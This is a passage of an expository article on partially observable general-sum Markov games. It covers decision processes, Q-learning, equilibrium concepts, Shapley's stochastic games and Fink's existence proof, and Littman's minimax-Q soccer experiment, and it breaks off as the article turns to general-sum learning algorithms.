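# Partially observable general-sum Markov games as a model of multi-agent learning

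## Decision processes, games and equilibria

A partially observable general-sum Markov game (POMG) is a mathematical model of several agents that act over time in one changing environment. Each agent receives its own, possibly incomplete, observations of the environment and its own reward, which may agree with the other agents' rewards, conflict with them, or partly do both. Examples include cars negotiating a junction and card players who hide their hands. Researchers use the model to study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents improve their behaviour by trial and error. The main theoretical question is whether agents that all learn at once, each for its own reward, eventually reach stable behaviour. This is not guaranteed in general, but researchers have proved it for some restricted classes of game.

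The model draws on the theory of decision processes, which deals with one agent in a changing environment, and on game theory, which deals with agents whose rewards depend on each other's choices.

### One agent that sees the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) and a reward function R(s, a, s′). The transition function gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. At each step the agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability that it picks each action in each state.

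The rewards in an endless process could add up to infinity, so the usual objective is the expected value of the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The sum is finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops after any given step.

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Mars rover that has to return to its base. It can drive straight down a steep slope, where it has an equal chance of reaching the base (reward 10) and being destroyed (reward −10). Or it can take a longer route through Site A and then Site B. It reaches Site A with probability 0.9, and Site B from there with probability 0.8. Completing either of these legs gives a reward of −1. If the rover fails, it gets stuck in the rocks permanently and receives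 −3. From Site B it always reaches the base and receives 10.

The tool for comparing the two routes is the Bellman equation. Write V(s) for the value of state s, meaning the highest expected discounted return that any policy can achieve from there. Then

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. With γ = 0.95, we can calculate the values backwards from the base. Site B has value 10, and site A has value 0.8 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) + 0.2 × (−3) = 6.2. At the start, the detour therefore has value 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95 × 6.2) + 0.1 × (−3), or about 4.1, while the slope has value 0. With γ = 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.03 for the detour, so the slope becomes the better choice. The discount factor is therefore part of the problem's definition,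 since changing it can change which policy is optimal.

Most MDPs contain loops, so one cannot solve the equation by working backwards from the end. It still has exactly one solution. Starting from any guess for V, one can evaluate the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An MDP also always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Neither property holds in general when the state is hidden or there are other agents.

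### Q-learning

Repeating the Bellman equation in this way requires knowing T and R. Q-learning does without them. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for every state and action, its estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, in which it took a in s, received r and arrived in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

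The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just experienced and the value in the table, and the step size α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old value. Suppose α = 0.5, and the rover's table holds 0 for driving on from Site A and the correct value, 10, for driving on from Site B. If the rover reaches Site B, the entry for Site A rises to 0.5 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) = 4.25. If it gets stuck, the entry moves towards −3 instead. Over many trips, as α is gradually reduced, the entry settles at 6.2.

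Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with bounded rewards the whole table converges to the correct values with probability 1, on these conditions:

- The environment is stationary: T and R do not change while the agent learns.
- The agent tries every action infinitely often in every state.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite. A step size of 1/k on the k-th try qualifies; a constant one does not, though practitioners often use one because it learns faster.
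- The agent stores the values in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action.

The conditions overlap somewhat. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that no step size exceeds 1, so the step sizes for a state-action pair can add up to infinity only if the agent keeps returning to that pair. Large problems call for a neural network or some other approximation instead of a table, and Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that global convergence guarantees are missing outside the tabular case.

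The stationarity condition causes trouble later, and the proof shows why. Watkins and Dayan imagine the agent writing each experience on a card and stacking the cards in order. They then define an artificial decision process played with this deck. To take action a in state s, the player searches down from the top for the most recent card that records a in s. With probability α, the step size used on that occasion, the player replays the card by collecting its reward and moving to its next state, with only the older cards left to draw on. Otherwise, the player discards the card and keeps looking. The Q-table holds exactly the optimal values of this card game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so the Q-values approach the correct ones.

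That last step is an argument about running averages, which Regehr and Ayoub take from the Robbins–Monro theorem. The theorem assumes that every sample has the same mean. If the environment drifts, old samples no longer describe it accurately.

Other agents can cause such drift. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, shows that when all the other agents follow fixed policies that depend only on the state, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP whose rewards and transitions are averages over the others' actions. Q-learning's guarantee then applies. Once the others start learning too, those averages change and the guarantee no longer applies.

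### One agent that does not see the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The model adds to the MDP a set of observations and a function O(o | s′, a) that gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. For example, a robot in an office building may see a corridor that looks like five other corridors.

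The simplest response is a memoryless policy, which reacts only to the latest observation, so the robot must behave identically in all places that look alike. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, observe that choosing actions at random helps somewhat, because the robot then sometimes acts differently in different corridors. To act really well, the robot must use its history, the sequence of its past observations and actions.

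Histories get longer with every step, but a POMDP agent can compress them without loss into a belief state, a probability b(s) for each state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

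Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look the same. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. An agent that runs into an end wall stays put. At first, the agent knows it is not at the goal and considers the other three squares equally likely. It then moves east twice and does not see the goal either time.

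| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east, again no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent does not see the goal, so it cannot be in the third square, which held a third of the probability. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 2/3 gives the third row. After two such moves, the agent is fairly sure it started beyond the goal and should turn round.

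The belief contains all the information in the history about the current state. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and an optimal policy for that MDP is optimal for the original problem. However, beliefs form a continuous space, which makes the problem much harder to solve, and the agent needs to know T and O to update its belief.

### Several agents and a single decision

A matrix game has multiple agents and no changing state. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, and each receives a reward that depends on all of the actions chosen. The agents' rewards sum to zero in a zero-sum game and are identical in a common-reward game. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards, so it includes both as special cases.

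Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. Any predictable choice loses to an opponent who knows it. An agent can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Playing each action with probability 1/3 earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does. Any other mixture does worse against some reply. For example, an agent that plays rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each loses an average of 1/4 per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

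The best average reward that an agent can guarantee itself against every possible reply is

v = maxₚ min_b Σₐ p(a) R(a, b),

where p is the agent's mixed strategy and b the opponent's action. In a two-agent zero-sum game this number is the minimax value, because the opponent has a mixed strategy that holds the agent to exactly v. Neither side would gain from knowing the other's mixture in advance. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.

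With general rewards, an opponent has no particular reason to hurt the agent, so the worst case is no longer a good guide. Game theorists instead use the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every finite matrix game has at least one if the agents may randomize over their actions. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both agents play each action with probability 1/3.

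The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues use, two agents who both cooperate get −1 each, and two who both defect get −3 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −5. Defecting is better whether the other agent cooperates (0 rather than −1) or defects (−3 rather than −5). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by deviating alone.

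A game can also have several equilibria. Suppose two agents each choose action A or B, and each gets 10 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one they should choose. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a Nash strategy "has no prescriptive force", whereas the strategy that achieves the minimax value guarantees at least that value whatever the opponent does. Their objection has some weight for learning agents, which have to choose actions long before they reach any equilibrium.

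### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Regret measures an agent's performance without reference to any equilibrium. After T rounds, an agent's regret is the total that the best single action in hindsight would have earned against the others' actual moves, minus the total the agent did earn. Suppose an agent plays scissors three times while its opponent plays rock, rock, paper. The agent earns −1, but playing paper every time would have earned 2, so its regret is 3. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round tends to zero.

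The matching equilibrium concept is the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). A CCE is a joint probability distribution over all agents' actions in which no agent would gain on average by committing in advance to one action while the others keep following the distribution. The distribution can correlate the agents' actions, as a traffic light coordinates drivers. In the game with actions A and B, a coin toss that sends both agents to A or both to B is a CCE. Each agent gets 10, but would average 5 by committing to either action in advance.

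Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but a CCE need not be a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the distribution that puts probability 1/3 on each of the three ties is a CCE, because both agents earn 0 and any fixed action would also earn 0 on average. Yet an agent told to play rock could infer that its opponent was also about to play rock, and would gain by switching to paper. This is still a CCE because the definition covers only deviations that an agent commits to before the joint action is sampled.

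If agents play a matrix game for T rounds and one round is then drawn uniformly at random, an agent's expected gain from having committed to its best fixed action is exactly its regret divided by T. The distribution of joint actions over the rounds therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria if every agent's average regret tends to zero. The agents do not need to know each other's rewards. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, note that several efficient algorithms keep regret in a matrix game on the order of √T even against hostile opponents, so the distance from equilibrium shrinks like 1/√T.

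The result applies only to average play, and the agents' current strategies may cycle forever. The average outcome may also be poor. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches to always defecting gains at least 1 for every round in which it would have cooperated, so mutual defection is the only CCE, and no-regret learners converge to it on average.

### How the models fit together

In a Markov game, the current state and all the agents' actions together determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A Markov game with one agent is an MDP, and one with a single state is a repeated matrix game. In a POMG, the state is also hidden and each agent receives its own observations. A POMG with one agent is a POMDP.

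| | The agents see the state | The state is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | Markov decision process (MDP) | Partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) |
| **Several agents** | Markov game | Partially observable Markov game (POMG) |

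## Stochastic games from Shapley to Fink and Takahashi, 1953 to 1964

Mathematicians studied Markov games, which they called stochastic games, for four decades before machine learning researchers took them up. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined the two-player zero-sum version and proved that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. By 1964 others had extended the theory to any number of players with unrelated rewards, though with a weaker conclusion.

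### Shapley's model

The game has finitely many states and two agents, called players. In state s, player 1 picks an action a and player 2 simultaneously picks an action b. Player 2 then pays player 1 the amount R(s, a, b), which may be negative. The game then either stops or moves to a state s′, where the players choose again. The probability of moving to s′ is P(s′ | s, a, b). Shapley required these probabilities to add up to less than 1 for every state and every pair of actions, and the remainder is the probability of stopping.

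The players add up the payments without discounting. Let q be the smallest stopping probability in the game and M the largest payment in either direction. The chance that play lasts beyond t rounds is at most (1 − q)ᵗ. Kalogiannis (2021) shows in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* that the expected total is therefore at most M + (1 − q)M + (1 − q)²M + …, which equals M/q. If no payment exceeds 10 and the game stops with probability at least 0.05 each round, neither player can expect to win more than 200.

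Stopping has the same effect on expected totals as discounting, as in an MDP. If the stopping probability is always 1 − γ, the players make the second payment with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on, so the expected total is the usual discounted sum. Conversely, a discounted game with transition function T becomes one of Shapley's if P = γT and play stops with probability 1 − γ. Shapley's version is slightly more general because the stopping probability may depend on the state and the actions. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit Shapley with noticing that the same methods cover both cases.

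John von Neumann had already proved that every finite matrix game has a value. A contemporary review of *Stochastic Games* points out that his theorem does not directly prove the same for stochastic games, because there is no upper limit on how long a play can last. A strategy can also depend on everything that has happened so far, so each player has infinitely many deterministic strategies.

### One matrix game for each state

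Shapley's solution was to summarize the future in one number per state. Suppose the players already knew the value V(s′) of every state they might reach. In state s they would then face an ordinary matrix game, whose entry for actions a and b is the payment now plus the expected value of what follows. Write "val" for the minimax value of a matrix game. The values of the states should then satisfy

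V(s) = val [ R(s, a, b) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ]

for every state s. If the game stops, nothing follows, so stopping contributes 0 to the sum.

This is the Bellman equation with val in place of max. If player 2 has only one action in every state, the two equations coincide. (The same replacement turns Q-learning into minimax-Q, the algorithm with which Markov games entered reinforcement learning in 1994.)

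So far the equation is only a plausible guess. V appears on both sides, so the equation might have no solution or several. A solution also might not be the value of the actual game, in which the players may use their memory of past rounds.

### Why the equation has exactly one solution

The proof starts from the fact that if no entry of a matrix game changes by more than d, the game's value changes by at most d. Suppose player 1 keeps using an optimal mixed strategy for the old matrix. Player 1 used to earn at least the old value against any reply, and no entry has fallen by more than d, so player 1 still earns at least the old value minus d. The same reasoning for player 2 shows that the value cannot have risen by more than d.

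Now let F be the operation that takes a list of guesses V, one for each state, and returns the right-hand side of the equation. Apply it to two different lists V and W, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. For a given state and pair of actions, the payment R is the same in both matrices, so the entries differ only by

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) [V(s′) − W(s′)].

The probabilities P add up to at most 1 − q, so this difference is at most (1 − q)D. The values of the two matrices therefore also differ by at most (1 − q)D. This makes F a contraction, meaning that applying it multiplies the distance between any two lists by at most a fixed factor below 1, here 1 − q. In a discounted game the factor is γ.

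There is therefore at most one solution. F leaves a solution unchanged, so the gap D between any two solutions must satisfy D ≤ (1 − q)D, which is possible only if D is 0.

A solution exists, and applying F repeatedly finds it. Any starting list V₀ gives V₁ = F(V₀), V₂ = F(V₁) and so on. Each step is at most 1 − q times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the lists converge. After t rounds the error is at most (1 − q)ᵗ times the initial error.

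If V₀ is 0 everywhere, Vₜ lists the values of the game that ends after t rounds. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, notes that the players in these shorter games have optimal strategies that depend on the state and the number of rounds left. In the unlimited game, the players always have the same amount of future ahead, so their optimal strategies need only depend on the state.

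### Why the solution is the value of the game

Let V now be the solution. For each state, player 1 works out an optimal mixed strategy for that state's matrix game and uses it whenever play is in that state. Since V(s) is the value of the matrix game in s, player 1 can be sure that in every round

expected payment now + expected V of the next state ≥ V of the current state,

whatever player 2 does. The same inequality applies to the next state, and to the one after that. Chaining t of them together gives

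expected payments in the first t rounds + expected V of the state after t rounds ≥ V of the starting state.

The chance that the game is still going after t rounds is at most (1 − q)ᵗ, so the second term on the left shrinks to zero. Player 1's expected total is therefore at least V of the starting state.

This argument holds even if player 2 remembers every past move and changes tactics at any time. By the same argument, player 2 has a stationary strategy that holds player 1 to at most V of the starting state. That number is therefore the value of the game, and both stationary strategies are optimal.

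The argument also holds approximately. Sorin shows in *Discounted Stochastic Games* that a player whose play is within ε of optimal in each matrix game is within ε/(1 − γ) of optimal in the whole game. With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.01 in each state leads to a loss of at most 0.2.

### A worked example

Renault uses a small game with only one state in which the players' choices still matter. Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column. Let the discount factor be 1/2.

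| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | pays 0, play continues | pays 1, play ends |
| **Bottom** | pays 1, play ends | pays 0, play ends |

Call the value of the game v. After Top and Left, the players face the same game again, one round later, so that entry is worth v/2. The matrix game is therefore

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | v/2 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 plays Top with probability p. Player 2 then expects to pay pv/2 + (1 − p) by choosing Left and p by choosing Right. Player 1 does best by making these equal, which requires p = 1/(2 − v/2). The expected payment is then p, so

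v = 1/(2 − v/2).

Multiplying out gives v² − 4v + 2 = 0, whose roots are 2 − √2 and 2 + √2. Player 1 can never win more than 1 in total, so v = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. It is optimal for player 1 to play Top with probability 0.586 and for player 2 to play Left with the same probability.

One can also reach the answer by iteration, starting from 0 and repeatedly putting the latest guess into the right-hand side:

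| Round | Guess for v | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.585 | 0.0004 |

The contraction argument promises only that each round at least halves the error. In this game each round cuts it to about a sixth.

The first guess, 0.5, is the value for players who ignore the future, who would play each action half the time. Against an opponent who always plays Right, this strategy would win player 1 only 0.5 on average. Player 1 does better by playing Top more often, because the combination of Top and Left only postpones the decision. The more the players care about the future, the less this delay reduces player 1's payoff. For a discount factor γ, Renault's formula gives v = 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which rises to 0.909 at γ = 0.99.

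The payments, probabilities and discount factor in the example are all rational, but the value is irrational. This cannot happen in an MDP, which has an optimal deterministic policy whose return solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. In a game, the optimal action probabilities depend on the continuation values, which depend in turn on those probabilities. Even a tiny game can therefore lead to a quadratic equation, and larger games can lead to equations of higher degree.

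Attia and Oliu-Barton found a different way to characterize the value, which treats each starting state separately. If both players use deterministic stationary strategies, the total payoff is a fraction N/D that one can compute from linear equations. Choose a trial number z and build a matrix with the entry N − zD for every pair of such strategies. The value of the stochastic game is the only z for which this matrix game has value 0. In the example the matrix is

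| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −z/2 | 1 − z |
| **Bottom** | 1 − z | −z |

and its value is 0 at z = 2 − √2, as it should be. One can search for z by repeatedly halving an interval. The drawback is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every deterministic stationary strategy of player 1. The number of these grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Many players with their own costs

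Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, dropped the assumption that the game is zero-sum. He had in mind firms that compete for a market over many periods, where each period's decisions affect the conditions all of them face in the next. His game allows any number of players, and each tries to minimize its own costs and has its own discount factor.

Fink looked for a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. This is a joint policy x, with one stationary policy per player, that is an equilibrium from every starting state.

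Fink first fixes the policies of all players but one. The remaining player then faces an ordinary MDP, whose Bellman equation minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards and has exactly one solution. Every joint policy x therefore determines a table of lowest costs, with one entry for each player and state. Fink shows that this table changes continuously with x.

Next, he collects the best replies. Let φ(x) be the set of all joint policies in which every player achieves its lowest cost against the others' policies in x. This set has the following properties:

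- It is never empty, because every player has at least one best reply.
- It is convex. In the Bellman equation, a player's expected cost is linear in its own action probabilities, so if two actions both achieve the minimum, every mixture of them does too.
- It has a closed graph. If a sequence of joint policies converges, and a sequence of best replies to them also converges, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the policies.

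Fink can now apply a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. Kakutani proved that if each point of a closed, bounded, convex set is assigned a non-empty convex subset of that set, and the graph of this assignment is closed, then at least one point lies in its own subset. The joint stationary policies form such a set, since each is a finite list of probabilities. Some joint policy x therefore lies in φ(x). Every player in x is playing a best reply to the others, so x is an equilibrium.

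The worked example, a special case, shows why convexity matters. Player 1's best reply is always to play Top if player 2 chooses Left with probability below 0.586, and always to play Bottom if that probability is above 0.586. At exactly 0.586, Top, Bottom and every mixture of them are equally good. Without the mixtures, the best reply would jump from Top to Bottom and miss the equilibrium.

It also shows that the proof does not give a method for finding the equilibrium. Suppose player 1 starts with Top and the players take turns switching to a best reply. Player 2 answers with Left, player 1 switches to Bottom, player 2 switches to Right, and player 1 switches back to Top, so the cycle repeats forever.

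No player can gain by deviating from the equilibrium to a policy that uses the history. When the other players keep to their stationary policies, each player faces an MDP, where no history-dependent policy can do better than the best stationary one.

Takahashi proved a parallel result in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (1964), which directly follows Fink's paper in the same volume of the same Hiroshima journal, and described the two proofs as closely related. He kept Shapley's stopping probability instead of using a discount factor. He also allowed infinitely many actions, such as any price between two limits, provided the action sets are compact and the payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. This required an extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, because a mixed strategy over infinitely many actions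 is not a finite list of probabilities. Takahashi applied the theorem to policies and continuation values together, whereas Fink computed the values first and applied it only to the policies.

### How the general case is weaker

A general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose two agents repeatedly play the game from the previous section, in which each chooses A or B and both get 10 if they match. With γ = 0.9, each agent gets a discounted total of 100 if both always choose A. If each agent instead tosses its own coin every round to choose, the expected total is 50 each. Both pairs of policies are stationary equilibria, because neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

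In a zero-sum game, it does not matter which optimal strategies the players pick. Player 1's strategy secures at least the value and player 2's concedes at most the value, so any pairing yields exactly the value. General-sum equilibria are not interchangeable. If one agent always chooses A, as in one equilibrium, and its partner always chooses B, as in another, the first agent gets nothing. Two agents could therefore each compute an equilibrium correctly but fail to play one because they chose different equilibria.

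Shapley's iteration does not carry over either. The obvious adaptation replaces val with the players' payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, which may have several equilibria. Even when there is only one, its payoffs can jump when the entries change slightly. Suppose player 1 gets c for Top and 0 for Bottom, whatever player 2 does, and player 2 gets 10 if player 1 plays Top and 0 otherwise. Lowering c from 0.01 to −0.01 makes player 1 switch from Top to Bottom, which cuts player 2's equilibrium payoff from 10 to 0. The contraction proof needs the value to change by no more than the entries do, which here is 0.02.

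Kakutani's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no general method for finding one. Computing a stationary equilibrium exactly is also hard in a formal sense. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2021) proved in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* that the problem is complete for FIXP, a class of exact fixed-point problems.

Restricting attention to stationary policies can also leave players worse off. In a zero-sum game, players cannot secure more by remembering the past, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma both can do better that way. The only stationary equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player −3 per round. Another strategy is to cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. If both players use it, a player who defects first gains 1 immediately (0 instead of −1) but loses 2 in every later round (−3 instead of −1). With discount factor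 γ, the later losses total 2γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 1 whenever γ is 1/3 or more, so cooperation is then an equilibrium too. Fink's theorem guarantees that some stationary equilibrium exists, but every player might prefer an equilibrium that uses memory.

### Games without discounting

Stationary strategies can fail even in zero-sum games if the players care about their long-run average payoff rather than a discounted total. The standard example is the Big Match, in which player 1 chooses Top or Bottom while player 2 chooses Left or Right. If player 1 chooses Top, the payoff is fixed for all later rounds, at 1 if player 2 chose Left and 0 if player 2 chose Right. If player 1 chooses Bottom, player 1 receives 0 against Left and 1 against Right, and play continues. If player 1 plays Top with any fixed positive probability, player 2 can always choose Right, and player 1 eventually receives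 0 in every round. If player 1 never plays Top, player 2 can hold the payoff to 0 by always choosing Left. Yet the value of the game is 1/2, and player 1 can get arbitrarily close to it by using the history of play.

*Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value in this long-run sense. In 2000 Nicolas Vieille showed that, for any positive margin, however small, every finite two-player general-sum game has a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than that margin by changing strategy alone (recounted in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, Flesch and Solan, 2022). For three or more players, researchers have settled only special cases. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) describes whether such strategies always exist as a foundational open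 problem.

### What the players can see

In all these models, every player sees the current state before choosing an action, though it may not know what the others will do or which state will come next. The proofs depend on players seeing the state, because a stationary strategy specifies a mixed action for each state, and a player can follow it only if it knows the current one.

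## Markov games enter reinforcement learning, 1994 to 2005

Michael Littman brought Markov games into machine learning in 1994. He had wanted to apply reinforcement learning to a video game called sumo, but realized that Q-learning could not produce a good strategy for it. Q-learning is designed to find a single best action in each state, but a sumo player sometimes has to act at random to fake out the opponent.

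Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the MDP with a model that includes other agents. His definition allows any number of agents, each with its own reward function. He solved only the case of two players with opposed rewards, and acknowledged that this leaves out phenomena such as cooperation.

Shapley had already introduced the model, and Littman added a way to learn the solution without knowing the rules of the game. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls learning only later that the model was better known as the stochastic game, and that the convergence result for value iteration dated from 1953, four years before MDPs. (The 1994 paper gives "stochastic game" as an alternative name but does not cite Shapley.) Littman had thought of Markov games as a generalization of MDPs, but historically MDPs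 came later, as a special case.

### Minimax-Q

Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps a table Q(s, a, o) with an entry for every state s, own action a and opponent's action o. It also stores a value V(s) and a mixed policy π(s) for each state. Every value starts at 1 and every policy starts uniform. In each step, the agent does the following:

1. It picks a random action with a fixed exploration probability, and otherwise draws an action from π(s).
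2. It observes the opponent's action o, its own reward r and the next state s′, and changes one entry of the table: Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [r + γV(s′)].
3. It solves a linear program for state s. The program finds the action probabilities p(a) that allow the largest number v for which Σₐ p(a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v holds for every o.
4. It stores those probabilities as π(s) and v as V(s).
5. It multiplies the step size α by a constant slightly below 1.

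The small game from the previous section, with discount factor 1/2, shows the effect of one update. Suppose the table holds the immediate payoffs, which are 1 for Top and Right and for Bottom and Left, and 0 for the other two pairs. The linear program then gives each action probability 1/2, and V is 0.5. If the players choose Top and Left, Player 1 receives nothing and play continues, so the target is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With α = 0.5, the entry for Top and Left rises from 0 to 0.125. Solving the new matrix raises both the probability of Top and V to 0.533. As α shrinks, further updates move both numbers towards the correct 0.586.

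Minimax-Q updates one entry at a time using the next state the agent reached, whereas Shapley's iteration updates every entry at once using the known transition probabilities. Minimax-Q relates to Shapley's iteration as Q-learning relates to the Bellman equation.

Littman could not at first prove that minimax-Q converges, but he and Csaba Szepesvári published a proof in 1996. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) gives a general theorem that makes such proofs easier. It reduces the problem of proving that a learner that updates entries one by one converges to proving that a simpler process that updates them all together converges. For minimax-Q, the simpler process is Shapley's contraction. Minimax-Q converges under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning, except that the players must try every pair of actions, not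 just every single action, infinitely often in every state.

Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that minimax-Q reaches the equilibrium even if the opponent never does, as long as the opponent keeps trying all its actions. This is possible because each entry in the table describes what follows from a pair of actions, one by each player, and that does not change when the opponent's policy does.

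Solving a linear program at every step is slow. Littman notes that zero-sum games with alternating moves, such as checkers and Go, do not need one because they always have a deterministic optimal policy. The agent can choose the move whose minimum value over the opponent's replies is highest.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a simplified game of soccer. Two players stand on different squares of a 4 by 5 grid, and one has the ball. Each chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the two moves take place in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the ball goes to the other player. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores one point, after which the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

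A good defender stands where the attacker wants to go, so it can block a predictable attacker indefinitely. Littman shows a position in which the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing randomly between standing still and moving south. A deterministic policy can therefore at best break even against an unknown defender.

He trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action. One learner of each type trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other trained against a second learner of its own type. Littman then froze all four policies and tested each against a random player, a deterministic player that he had written by hand, and a "challenger". The challenger was a new Q-learner that had trained specifically to beat that one policy. These are the percentages of completed games that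 each policy won:

| Policy | Trained against | Random player | Hand-built player | Its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

Results against the first two opponents reveal little about how good the policies are. Every policy beat the random player. The Q-learner trained in self-play had the best record against the hand-built player, but Littman found on inspection that it had learned, by luck, a perfect defence against that particular opponent. The other Q-learner had settled on an unsuitable strategy, and Littman thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed the two results.

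The challengers provide the real test because each can use Q-learning to search for weaknesses in a frozen policy. The frozen policy is part of the environment, so the challenger faces an ordinary MDP. Neither of the original policies trained with Q-learning won a game against its challenger, largely because they were deterministic and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

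The minimax-Q policies held up much better, but an optimal policy would at least break even, and the better of the two lost five games for every three it won. Littman calls it beatable "but only barely so", which seems generous. The policies probably had too little training. Two players on 20 squares, with the ball in either's possession, make 760 states. With 25 pairs of actions in each state, the table has 19,000 entries, so a million steps update each entry about 53 times on average. The step sizes also shrank faster than the later proof allows. The proof requires their sum to be infinite, but Littman multiplied α by 0.9999954 after each step, which limits the sum to about 217,000 however long training lasts.

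Some researchers objected to freezing the policies, because an agent that keeps learning might not need to randomize. It can change its behaviour once the opponent starts to exploit it. Littman had anticipated this objection in 1994, noting that a devious opponent could lead such an agent to learn a poor policy and then take advantage of it. In his retrospective he gives more weight to another criticism, that an uncooperative training opponent may keep minimax-Q from ever seeing large parts of the game. He prefers R-Max, a later algorithm that builds a model of the game and assigns the maximum reward to every unfamiliar state. The agent therefore seeks out such states, and it takes at most a polynomial number of poor actions.

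### Three attempts at the general case

Littman expected to have something to report on general-sum games by the next conference deadline. In retrospect, he writes that it is "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved".

The first attempts kept the structure of minimax-Q and changed only how an agent computes the value of a state from the Q-values:

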